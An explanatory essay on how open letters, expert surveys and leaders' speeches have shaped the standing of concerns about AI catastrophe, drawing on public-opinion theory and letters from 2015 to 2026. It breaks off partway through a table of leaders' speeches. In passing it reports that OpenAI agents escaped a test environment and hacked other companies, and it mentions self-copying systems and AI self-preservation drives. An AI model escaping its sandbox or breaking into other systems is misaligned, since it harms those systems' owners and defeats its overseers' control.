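# What leaders, executives and the press say about artificial general intelligence, and what it does to the standing of AI risk concerns

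## How a public statement could change the standing of a concern

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people, though definitions vary and speakers often don't give theirs. Prominent people talk about it very differently. Donald Trump, the US president, has said that whoever wins AI wins, which presents AI as a contest between states. In May 2023 hundreds of scientists, executives and other public figures signed the Statement on AI Risk, a single sentence that ranks extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Its organisers hoped it would make such fears easier to voice.

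That hope depends on the claim that when well-known people voice a worry, others come to regard it as respectable. Political scientists and sociologists have studied the parts of this claim for decades, mostly on other subjects, such as wars, a trade agreement and the survival of hospitals. Their work provides terms for describing this kind of influence and some reasons to doubt the claim.

### The basic terms

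Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people in nearly every intellectual task. The word has become harder to interpret in American sources since 29 September 2026, when the White House adopted "Super Intelligence" (SI) as its replacement for the term "AI". AI risk concerns are claims that advanced AI could cause catastrophe, including human extinction or lasting loss of human control. They don't include present harms such as bias and fraud. An elite is a person or body whose public statements are widely reported because of office, wealth, scientific reputation or control of a news outlet. Presidents, chief executives and prize-winning computer scientists can all be elites, though they may agree on very little.

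Elites rarely state facts without framing them. The communication scholar Robert Entman described framing as selecting some aspects of a perceived reality and making them more prominent, to promote a definition of the problem, a cause, a moral judgement or a remedy (quoted in Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022, *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*). In the race frame, the problem is falling behind, the cause is a rival state (usually China, for an American speaker) and the remedy is speed. In the extinction frame, the danger comes from the technology itself and the people building it, and the remedy is caution.

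The same frame can support different positions. Brewer and colleagues give the example of a "public accountability" frame, which could justify funding AI research on national security grounds or banning government use of facial recognition. Most people who use the race frame want faster development, but someone who believed in the race could just as well want a treaty to end it.

An elite cue is a signal of where a known person or party stands, which people use as a shortcut to forming their own opinion. The messenger effect is the change in opinion caused by who is speaking when the wording stays the same. Some speakers back their words with a costly signal, an act that supports the statement and requires a real sacrifice from them, such as delaying a product.

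Salience is how important people think an issue is compared with others, as distinct from what they believe about it. News outlets can raise an issue's salience a good deal by covering it heavily, whatever people conclude about it. This effect is called agenda-setting.

Securitization means presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that exceptional measures become acceptable. The term comes from the Copenhagen School, a group of security theorists around Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver. In their theory, a speaker can only attempt this, and the issue leaves ordinary politics if the relevant audience accepts the attempt. Warnings about losing an AI race present the nation as threatened and can be used to justify clearing obstacles out of developers' way, while warnings about extinction present humanity as threatened and can be used to justify stopping developers. A government that already treats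 the race as an emergency may have little patience for warnings about extinction.

### Legitimacy, and what it is not

Most researchers who write about legitimacy start from the sociologist Mark Suchman's 1995 definition. *Organizational Legitimacy* (Deephouse, Bundy and colleagues, 2016) gives it as a general perception or assumption that an entity's actions are "desirable, proper, or appropriate" within some social system of norms, values, beliefs and definitions. Suchman and Deephouse have since recommended that scholars drop "desirable", because it invites confusion with reputation and status. The definition concerns organizations, but the chapter allows that many of its refinements may apply to other subjects. By extension, a concern is legitimate when people generally see it as proper and deserving of a serious hearing, whether or not they share it.

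*Managing Legitimacy* (Suchman, 1995) distinguishes three kinds of legitimacy. Pragmatic legitimacy comes from the audience's self-interest. For example, an insurer wants to hear about loss-of-control scenarios because it may have to price them. Moral legitimacy comes from a judgement that something is right, as when a citizen doubts the danger but still thinks that companies owe an answer to everyone they put at risk. Cognitive legitimacy comes from being comprehensible and taken for granted. AI catastrophe would have it once a civil servant could list it in a national risk register, alongside floods and pandemics, without being asked why.

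Deephouse and colleagues also propose four states of organizational legitimacy: accepted (not recently examined), proper (recently examined and found legitimate), debated, and illegitimate. A concern that eminent scientists dispute in public is in the debated state. The chapter treats this state as unstable because people feel pressure to judge most cases either legitimate or illegitimate. If the same is true of ideas, a well-placed statement could matter more during a dispute than before or after it.

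Whether a concern is seen as legitimate, how many people agree with it, how salient it is and whether it leads to policy are separate questions. A minister may think extinction from AI very unlikely and still consider the concern legitimate enough to fund a team to study it. A voter may tell a pollster that AI could end humanity but rank that risk below the price of groceries. Ridicule can keep a concern in the news for a week while making people less willing to take it seriously. A legislature may pass a strict AI law because it is worried about fraud or foreign rivals, while a concern that officials respect may lead to no law at all.

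### From statement to lasting change

A public statement changes what people think only if several things happen in order. News outlets have to report it, which they usually do in a line or two and often with their own framing. People have to come across it and understand it, and some of them have to accept it. That acceptance then has to last beyond the week's news. Success at one step is poor evidence of success at the next.

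Press coverage is a less neutral channel than it looks. Deephouse and colleagues note that prestige outlets such as *The New York Times* often set the agenda for less prestigious ones, so one editor's decision can affect coverage in many outlets. They add that the media both reflect and influence public opinion, which makes it hard to tell from coverage alone which shaped the other. Social media has weakened the prestige outlets' influence, and some audiences bypass the press altogether. A researcher, for example, may read an open letter in full the day it appears.

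The political scientist John Zaller put the next two steps into an equation in 1992. Enns (2007), in *The Uniform Nature of Mass Opinion*, reproduces it:

Pr(change) = Pr(reception) × Pr(acceptance | reception)

The chance that a person changes an opinion equals the chance of receiving a message times the chance of accepting it once received. Magazinnik (2020) lists the axioms behind this equation in *Microfoundations of Public Opinion*, a set of MIT lecture slides. Under the reception axiom, people who are more engaged with an issue are more likely to receive messages about it. Under the resistance axiom, people resist arguments that conflict with their political leanings, but only if they know enough to see the conflict. Attentive people are therefore more likely to hear a message, but less likely to accept it when it conflicts with their politics. Someone with a 0.9 chance of hearing a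 warning and a 0.1 chance of accepting it is as likely to change their opinion (0.09) as someone with a 0.1 chance of hearing it and a 0.9 chance of accepting it.

Under the resistance axiom, people resist a message that conflicts with their politics only if they can see the conflict, and elite cues help them see it. A warning about AI catastrophe isn't clearly associated with the left or the right, so many listeners have no partisan reason to reject it until a leader they trust gives them one.

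In Zaller's Receive-Accept-Sample model, people hold a stock of considerations for and against an issue rather than a finished opinion. They answer a survey question by averaging whichever considerations come to mind, and recent ones come to mind first. Zaller (1992), in *Basic processes of “attitude change”*, therefore treats attitude change as a lasting shift in the balance of that stock, which alters how a person will probably answer for a long time afterwards. A poll taken the morning after a famous scientist's warning may show only that the warning is still fresh in people's minds.

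### A worked example

Real audiences seldom hear only one side. Zaller (1991), in *Information, Values, and Opinion*, extended the model to two opposing flows of messages. A small example with invented numbers shows why the extension matters.

Suppose 1,000 voters have never thought much about AI catastrophe. Of these, 400 support party A, 400 support party B, and 200 support neither. A group of scientists issues a warning that every voter hears, so the chance of reception is 1. Each voter who hears it has a 0.3 chance of accepting it. The chance that a voter changes their view is therefore 1 × 0.3 = 0.3, and about 300 voters do, in equal proportion across the three groups.

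Now suppose that the leader of party B calls the same warning a scare story. Of B's supporters, 300 hear the leader, and their chance of accepting the warning drops to 0.1. The other 100 don't hear the leader and stay at 0.3. The number of B's supporters who accept the warning falls from 120 to 300 × 0.1 + 100 × 0.3 = 60. With 120 from party A and 60 from the unaligned, the total is 240. The national figure falls from 30% to 24%, and the parties now differ by 15 percentage points (30% in A and 15% in B).

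Suppose further that A's supporters dislike B's leader so much that the attack raises their chance of acceptance to 0.4. This produces 160 converts among them and brings the total back up to 280, or 28%, nearly where it began. The gap between the parties is 25 points. The concern has arguably lost legitimacy, since supporters of one party now have a reason to refuse to consider it, but a pollster who published only the national average would report almost no change.

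### How well the model holds up

Enns disputes the role of reception. He argues that the balance of the messages a person receives matters, not their number. If 20 messages push one way and 10 the other, a person with a 0.1 chance of receiving any given message and a person with a 0.9 chance will both find, on average, that two-thirds of the messages they receive push the first way, though the second person receives nine times as many. Reception then largely stops mattering, and the opinions of attentive and inattentive people should shift together. Enns found this pattern in American opinion on the Vietnam War and on defence spending. His argument requires inattentive people to receive at least some messages, and it works best when different outlets shift their coverage together. For AI risk, it implies that one famous warning matters less than the running ratio of warnings to reassurances.

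Dobrzynska and Blais (2005), in *The RAS Model*, tested Zaller's version on the 1988 Canadian election, when the parties fought over a free trade agreement with the United States. They used interviews with 3,609 voters, about 80 on each of the campaign's 47 days. Reception worked roughly as Zaller expected, with 65% of the most politically aware third knowing where the parties stood on ties with the United States, against 30% of the least aware third. Acceptance did not, because aware voters were no better than others at matching their opinion to their leanings. Among voters whose leanings ran against the agreement, estimated support collapsed over the campaign at every level of awareness, and slightly more among the least aware. Dobrzynska and Blais suggest that in an intense enough debate, anyone who gets the parties' messages can connect them to their own values. They also complain that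 the model's predictions depend on how intense and how familiar the messages are, and that since nobody has specified those qualities precisely, it is too easy to explain any result after the fact. This complaint applies to any use of the model on AI.

Zaller (2012), in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, stands by the core of his model but thinks his book understated the limits of elite influence. He cites work by Gabriel Lenz showing that party supporters readily adopt their leaders' positions on major issues but give those positions little weight when they vote, so they may only be saying they agree. Zaller also concedes that politicians often choose their positions by guessing what the public wants or will soon want. A leader who warns about AI after sensing that voters are uneasy has followed public opinion, even if polls show more concern afterwards.

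The equation also leaves out an important way that a public statement can affect legitimacy. Deephouse and colleagues distinguish propriety, a person's own judgement that something is appropriate, from validity, the collective judgement. Someone can hear a Nobel laureate's warning, reject it, and still conclude that serious people now discuss the subject. The concern has then gained standing, even though nothing has changed in Zaller's terms.

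Thaler, Sievert and colleagues (2026), in *Microlevel Judgments of Organizational Legitimacy*, tested how much signs of other people's approval of an organization affect a person's own judgement of it. In two experiments, 1,866 people in Germany read short accounts of an organization running a public task, which varied in whether authorities and ordinary citizens approved of it. In the first experiment, people rated the organization 0.49 points higher when authorities approved of it than when they criticized it, and 0.24 points higher when citizen support was strong than when it was weak. The second experiment, about a COVID-19 testing and vaccination centre, included versions with no information about approval. Compared with those versions, strong citizen support raised ratings by 0.36 points, while approval from authorities made no statistically clear difference. But criticism from authorities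 outweighed strong support from citizens. In both experiments, people also gave a private company lower ratings for doing what they saw as a public body's job.

These were organizations, and ideas may not behave the same way. If they do, a president's scorn may lower a concern's standing more than a president's approval would improve it, and people may first ask whether the speaker is the right sort of person to raise the concern at all.

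### Three audiences, six kinds of evidence

A public statement could easily succeed with one audience and fail with another. The public mostly hears about these statements through the news. AI researchers can judge the technical claims for themselves, and have careers and funding at stake. Officials watch voters, experts and rival governments, and only they can turn a concern into law.

Several kinds of evidence bear on how a public statement could change the standing of a concern, and each has gaps. Speeches, letters and testimony establish who said what and when, but not whether anyone was persuaded. Studies of news coverage can measure how often outlets carried a statement and how they framed it, but not what readers took from it. Experiments on messages isolate the effect of wording, but because researchers make participants read the message, the results cannot show how many people would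 otherwise have come across it. Experiments on messengers isolate the effect of the speaker's identity, usually without the rebuttals that a real speaker would attract. Repeated polls track belief and salience over time but cannot by themselves identify which event changed them. Laws and new institutions show that officials acted, but not whether they did so out of fear of catastrophe.

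## Open letters, and whether their signers spoke for the field

Since 2015, people who worry about advanced AI have tried to get their concern taken more seriously by collecting signatures, most notably on seven collective statements. In the first, scientists and entrepreneurs asked for more research. By October 2025, scientists, clergy and politicians were calling for a prohibition.

### A worry from outside the field

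For decades AGI was a poor subject to build an AI career on. The field's founders had promised human-level machines, funders had lost patience more than once, and most researchers had settled on narrower problems such as recognising speech or images. The term AGI caught on in the 2000s among a small group who wanted to return to the founders' goal. Worrying about AGI was even less respectable than pursuing it, because it meant believing both that AGI was within reach and that it would be dangerous. In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, compared such concerns to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

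The most famous early warnings came from people who did no AI research. In October 2014 Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, told an audience at MIT that with AI "we are summoning the demon". Two months later the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". Both men sat on the scientific advisory board of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that had started working on large risks to humanity that year.

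The institute circulated an open letter at its first conference, in Puerto Rico in January 2015, and published it on 12 January. More than 150 people signed at first, including Hawking, Musk, the founders of the AI company DeepMind, and Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook. The letter called for research on making AI robust and beneficial, with a twelve-page list of topics attached. Its four paragraphs devote as much space to ending disease and poverty as to "pitfalls", and loss of control to a superintelligence comes at the end of the attachment. Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who co-founded the institute, wanted a text that people who feared superintelligence could sign alongside people like the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, who thought one-sided press coverage was damaging the field. This made the letter easy to sign, so a signature is weak evidence that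 the signer was afraid. Musk gave the institute $10 million for research grants the same month.

In January 2017 the institute brought more than 100 researchers, economists, lawyers and philosophers to Asilomar, in California, where they drew up 23 principles for AI research, each supported by at least 90% of the participants. One is that developers should avoid cutting corners on safety in a race, and another is that people should plan for catastrophic and existential risks in proportion to their expected impact. Afterwards 1,797 AI and robotics researchers and 3,923 other people signed the principles. Yann LeCun signed, although he considers the chance of an AI catastrophe effectively zero, as Field (2025) notes in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants an indefinite halt to training large models, also signed. Since both men could accept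 the principles, signing committed nobody to much, but it did mean that more than a thousand researchers had endorsed a document that mentioned existential risk. The California legislature passed a resolution supporting the principles in 2018.

### The pause letter and the reply to it

In March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the signers of the institute's next major letter called on all AI labs to stop training more powerful models for at least six months. They cited machine-made propaganda, the automation of jobs, human obsolescence and loss of control. More than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders signed initially, according to Goudarzi (2023), and the total later passed 30,000. The organisers at first accepted names without checking each one, which drew complaints even from people who shared their fears.

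Musk signed, along with Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. For AI researchers, the most significant signer was probably Yoshua Bengio. He had won the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for work on deep learning, the technique behind GPT-4. He shared the award with Geoffrey Hinton and LeCun, who did not sign the letter.

The letter made a specific demand, a six-month pause, which gave people something definite to reject. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. Bill Gates doubted that asking one group to pause would solve anything. Yudkowsky thought six months was far too short. No lab paused, and a year later the institute noted that companies had instead invested vast sums in training larger models.

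The reply most relevant to the letter's authority came from four AI ethics researchers whose work it cited. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell had written a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, and within days of the letter they published a statement rejecting its use of their work. They argued that AI's harms come from what companies already do, such as exploiting workers, taking data and concentrating power. They wanted governments to require companies to disclose how they build their systems and to answer for the results, and they thought the people most affected by these systems should help decide what happens to them.

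Part of this criticism was too strong, since the pause letter did name propaganda and lost jobs. But the reply also raised a problem about expertise that the letter's defenders couldn't settle by citing Bengio. People who study how deployed systems affect their users are AI experts too, and some of the best known had publicly refused to support the letter. Later experiments tested the separate question of whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms.

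### One sentence in May 2023

Hinton left Google that spring. Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, writes that Hinton had held back from criticising any company while he worked there, and that he began a tour of public warnings after he quit. Giving up his job was some evidence that he meant the warnings, although a 75-year-old of his reputation could afford to retire. It mattered more that he no longer had an employer whose product he might be promoting or protecting.

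On 30 May his name appeared first on the *Statement on AI Risk* from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco. David Krueger, an AI researcher then at Cambridge, had suggested a one-sentence statement, and the signers agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority". More than 350 people signed at first, including more than 100 professors of AI. This time the organisers verified every signer by email or personal contact, according to the centre's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

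Because the statement was short, it attracted people who had not signed the pause letter. Meyer lists Altman, Hinton, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Daniela Amodei of Anthropic and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, along with the constitutional lawyer Laurence Tribe, the former Estonian president Kersti Kaljulaid and the climate campaigner Bill McKibben. The early list did not include Musk, Wozniak or anyone from Meta.

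More experts can sign a letter that makes fewer claims. Suppose a letter makes five claims, 80% of experts accept each one, and their views on the five are unrelated. Only 0.8⁵, or about 33%, accept all five and can sign without reservation, while 80% could sign a letter that made just one of the claims. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, gave a similar reason for brevity. He told Meyer that people might object to small details in a longer text, and he told the *New York Times* that a long menu of interventions "dilutes the message", as the Columbia Journalism Review reported.

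The sentence leaves out how likely extinction is, how soon it might come, how AI would cause it, who should act and what anyone should give up. A professor who put the chance at 1% could sign next to one who put it at 50%, and so could an executive who believed the safest course was for their own company to build the technology first. Meyer thinks this vagueness helped attract Altman and Amodei, because the statement implied that their technology was powerful without limiting what they could do with it. The signatures therefore show wide agreement that the danger deserves attention, but little about what the signers would do about it.

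The centre also presented the names carefully. Its website labels each signer either "AI Scientists" or "Other Notable Figures". Hassabis and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, have the first label, while Altman has the second. The press release mentions people who wrote standard textbooks and the two most-cited computer scientists (Hinton and Bengio). It also mentions three Turing Award winners, but the third, Martin Hellman, is a cryptographer whom the website places among the other notable figures. According to the release, the coalition was "establishing" extinction from AI as one of the world's most important problems, but a list of names cannot establish that.

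The organisers' stated aim in the website's preamble is more modest: to make the worst fears easier to voice and to create "common knowledge" of how many experts share them. Common knowledge requires more than private agreement, because each person also has to know that the others know. HOLO's *AI Poses Extinction Risk, Industry Leaders Warn in Open Letter* called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their worries only in private. If that is right, some of the statement's effect came from revealing existing opinions rather than changing anyone's mind.

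After May 2023, critics could no longer say that only physicists, philosophers and businessmen feared advanced AI. Two of the three scientists who shared the Turing Award for deep learning were now publicly worried, and the third publicly disagreed with them. The concern had gained standing, moving from being ignored to what Deephouse and colleagues call the debated state. Scholars then began to cite the list of signers as evidence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), for example, argues that the warnings should be taken seriously because so many leading experts signed, many of them independent of industry. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, writes that the question has moved from the margins to mainstream scientific and policy debate. The signatures don't fully explain that shift, because ChatGPT and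 GPT-4 had appeared in the six months before May 2023 and impressed many researchers directly.

### Red lines, a prohibition and a letter from the companies

At the United Nations General Assembly on 22 September 2025, the journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa announced a global call for AI red lines. More than 200 politicians and scientists had signed it, including ten Nobel laureates, the former Colombian president Juan Manuel Santos, Hinton and Bengio. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do or be used for. Their examples included a role for AI in nuclear warfare and systems that copy themselves without permission, but they left the choice of red lines to governments.

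The May 2023 statement had centred on extinction, but more than two years later the three nonprofits behind the call deliberately chose a different focus. They later said that the word "extinction" would have stopped most heads of state and organisations from signing, and that policymakers found "losing meaningful human control" more concrete. Days after the announcement, Michael Kratsios, Donald Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI.

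A month later, the Future of Life Institute went further with a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until the public strongly supports it and scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) counted more than 700 signers at the launch on 22 October, and the Center for AI Safety later put the total above 50,000.

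The organisers' main selling point for this statement was the breadth of its signers. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by the blogger Zvi, lists the ten names at the top of the website, starting with Bengio, Hinton and Russell. The other seven are Wozniak, the entrepreneur Richard Branson, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the retired admiral Mike Mullen and Joe Crowley. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, adds Prince Harry, two evangelical leaders and an AI adviser to the pope. Bannon and Rice know little about machine learning, but they are useful as elite cues, because a Republican who sees Bannon's name or a Democrat who sees Rice's has less reason to think the concern belongs to the other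 party.

Several signers endorsed the text with reservations or their own interpretation. Nate Soares, a researcher who thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone, would have written it differently, according to Zvi. Russell said in Hardin's release that it was not a ban or a moratorium "in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures on a technology that its developers say might cause extinction. The text is stricter than Russell's description, because it uses the word "prohibition" and requires broad scientific consensus before the prohibition can be lifted, so a sizeable group of dissenting scientists could keep it in place indefinitely.

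The signers of *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) were qualified by their jobs at the leading AI companies. On 28 July 2026 they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They wrote that their companies might be close to automating AI research, that capabilities could then advance faster than anyone could control them, and that competition kept each company and country from slowing down alone. A week earlier OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two other companies, as Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

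*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the first day's list, has 1,134 signers, and Willison (2026) counted 1,324 a few days later. They included Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines. Meta's leaders had not signed in 2023. But 267 of the first 1,134, nearly a quarter, withheld their names, so some employees apparently still thought that signing openly could harm them. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wrote that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. Establishing common knowledge was also the stated purpose of the May 2023 statement.

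Zvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the employees asked for the means to slow down later and did not ask anyone to slow down now. OpenAI endorsed the aim as a company, and Altman said that the world might have to pace AI development. The letter made it much harder to claim that only outsiders were worried, but it also made the signers' motives easier to suspect, since only people paid by an AI company could sign.

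Open letters had become routine by then. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* describes one from early 2026, in which hundreds of employees urged the two companies to refuse military demands over mass surveillance and autonomous killing. On 13 July more than 200 economists, AI researchers and executives warned about the economic effects of AI, according to CMS's *We Must Act Now* (2026). Willison describes another July letter, which defended open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. On 3 September the legislators behind three state AI laws called the summer's incidents a "warning shot" in the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026).

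### Whether the signers came from one network

The Future of Life Institute organised four of the seven main statements, and Bengio signed at least five. Critics have concluded that the letters overstate how many people reached the same view independently.

Shazeda Ahmed and her co-authors developed this argument in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024). They describe an "AI safety epistemic community", a set of overlapping groups that share moral convictions and ways of judging evidence. Its ideas come largely from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and from longtermism, which gives great weight to future generations. The study looks at four activities that hold the community together: web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. Large donations support this work, and members move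 into technology companies, universities and policy organisations, where they continue to shape the debate. On this account, a hundred signatures from this community may contain far less information than a hundred separate judgements.

This explains who drafts the letters better than it explains who signs them. Norvig, McKibben and Hinton had made their careers and reputations outside the community the study describes. The study doesn't measure what share of any letter's signers belonged to that community or took its money. Cause and effect could also run the other way, since people who are already worried have good reason to join organisations that work on the problem. The network may still have influenced which researchers heard about a letter early and which were personally asked to sign.

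Hendrycks answered the charge of neglecting present harms by saying that societies can manage several risks at once, so the choice was "yes/and" rather than "either/or". Hinton could point to the job he had left. Some insiders accept part of the criticism. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that the nonprofit Palisade Research published interviews in September 2026 with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. One of them, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, told viewers to be suspicious of her because the company pays her. Palisade acknowledged that it had recruited through its own contacts, that those who agreed mostly had something to say, and that safety staff were overrepresented. Many open letters have the same selection biases, which their organisers seldom acknowledge.

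### What researchers say when asked in bulk

A survey that invites every author at the major conferences avoids some of this selection. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has run one since 2016. Among other things, respondents estimate the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species. They also estimate when there will be an even chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, which the survey calls high-level machine intelligence.

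| Survey taken | Invited | Responses | Median chance of extinction or similar | Even chance of high-level machine intelligence by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | about 4,270 | 738 | 5% | 2059 |
| Autumn 2023 | about 20,000 | 2,778 | 5% | 2047 |
| December 2024 | 19,874 | 2,052 | 10% | 2042 |

AI Impacts published the last of these only in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026) describes its method and results. The researchers invited people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% responded, and 1,580 remained after the researchers removed those they had invited by mistake. The mean answer to the extinction question was 18.3%, well above the median, because a minority gave very high figures. Across three versions of the question, 51% of 1,489 respondents gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%.

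AI Impacts ran its 2022 survey before ChatGPT, the pause letter and Hinton's departure from Google. Even then, 48% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. According to *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, 69% wanted society to give AI safety research more priority, up from 49% in 2016. So the famous signers of 2023 didn't create the concern among their colleagues, and at most made it easier to admit.

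The median doubled between 2023 and 2024, but opinion seems to have shifted towards concern by much less than a factor of two. People tend to answer in round numbers, and AI Impacts had remarked in 2022 that the median sat close to the divide between 5% and 10%. If 49% of respondents say 10% or more and the rest say 5% or less, the median is 5%. If two or three in every hundred then raise their answers to 10%, the median becomes 10%. In 2023 between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance, depending on the wording, and in 2024 the pooled figure was 51%.

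Low response is a bigger problem. The 51% amounts to about 760 people, fewer than 4% of the addresses that AI Impacts wrote to, and the views of the rest can only be inferred. At least one prominent sceptic, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions for the 2023 survey and declined to take part. He told Scientific American, for its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of the questions took the "AI-doomer" perspective and that some asked respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist. If others refused for the same reason, the results overstate concern. Missing company researchers may also bias the results, because the leading AI companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts draws its sample. Nobody knows whether including more of these researchers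 would raise or lower the figures.

Forecasts also depend heavily on how the question is worded. In the 2024 survey, researchers asked when machines could automate every occupation gave a median date of 2098, 56 years later than the date for machines that outperform people at every task. The two events are so similar that a gap this size suggests many respondents had no settled forecast.

Researchers also mention extinction less often when nobody asks about it. Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) takes the 3% in its title from a University College London survey that used open-ended questions. Intelligibberish is a minor website. The figure doesn't necessarily contradict AI Impacts' findings, because open-ended questions measure which concerns come to mind, while AI Impacts asked what researchers believe.

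In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome. Hinton, the most famous signer, is gloomier than the typical respondent. In September 2026 he told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone, potentially within a decade, "doesn't seem unreasonable", according to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* The median researcher also gave 10%, but in answer to a question that had no time limit and included outcomes short of extinction.

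These figures now circulate well beyond the profession. Kauk asked 241 language models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question and got a typical answer of about 10%. He cautions that the answers probably reflect the models' training data, including published expert polls. A chatbot's estimate may therefore not be independent of the expert surveys.

### Why experts disagree

To find out what lies behind the disagreement, Field emailed 1,090 people, mainly authors from NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and 111 answered. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers, most of them from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey.

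Field found two clusters of belief among his respondents. Some saw AI as a controllable tool, thought that people could switch off a misbehaving system, and considered catastrophic risks overstated. Others expected advanced systems to develop drives of their own, such as self-preservation. The two groups had also read different things. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. This is the idea, basic to AI safety, that systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with such ideas than from disagreement with them.

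His data support this only weakly. The correlation between knowing the concept and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief. People who are already worried also have more reason to read the literature.

Two of his other results are more relevant to legitimacy. Of his respondents, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. These figures add up to 120%, so if everyone rated both statements, at least 20% of the sample agreed with both. These people think the fears are exaggerated but that their profession should take them seriously, which is very close to treating a concern as legitimate without sharing it.

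Field also assigned each participant one of four texts at random: an argument by Russell, an older warning by the computer scientist Bill Joy, a vivid scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a *Wired* article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Participants found Russell's the most convincing. None of the texts changed their beliefs much, and the small shift towards concern was not statistically significant. Only 87 people reached the last third of the survey, about 22 per text, so the test could have missed a modest effect. Still, the result suggests that a single text by an eminent colleague rarely changes an expert's mind immediately.

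How well the signers represented the field depends on what they asked for. 69% of researchers want safety research to have more priority, so a statement that extinction risk deserves priority isn't far from the professional mainstream, though some of those researchers may have had lesser dangers in mind. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) provides similar evidence. Its panel of 272 international experts, consulted in three rounds in late 2025, judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 under business as usual. But the panel counted losses of $100 billion as a catastrophe, which is far less severe than extinction.

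Support for a prohibition is harder to find. When the superintelligence statement appeared, Tegmark said "experts want to ban it". A year later, between 1 and 9 October 2026, the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers who had published or contributed to papers on AI. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that nearly 40% thought companies should slow the development of the most advanced systems. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), apparently describing the same poll, reports that more than half favoured slowing or stopping. Of the respondents, 48.5% expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run and 29% expected it to be bad. The sample was small, and the researchers answered less than three months after OpenAI's agents had broken into other companies' systems, when support for slowing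 down was probably higher than usual.

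## What heads of government have said

Some former presidents signed the open letters, but leaders in office have mostly given their views in speeches, where they can endorse, soften or ridicule a warning. Their words affect officials more directly than a scientist's do. A civil servant can put a risk on an agenda if the head of government is known to take it seriously, but may prefer not to if the head of government has called it a hoax.

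### Speeches from 2016 to early 2025

Five early speeches and interviews differ in the problem they name, its cause and the remedy.

| Speaker | Problem | Cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barack Obama, US president, October 2016 | Attacks on critical systems, lost jobs | Hostile states and groups, automation | Public research money, light regulation at first |
| Vladimir Putin, Russian president, September 2017 | A monopoly on AI | One country getting far ahead | Russian leadership, with the know-how shared |
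| Ursula von der Leyen, European Commission president, September 2023 | Harm up to and including extinction | Progress faster than developers expected | Guardrails, global governance, support for innovation |
| Rishi Sunak, British prime minister, October 2023 | Terrorist misuse, loss of control | Companies checking their own products | Government testing, no rush to regulate |
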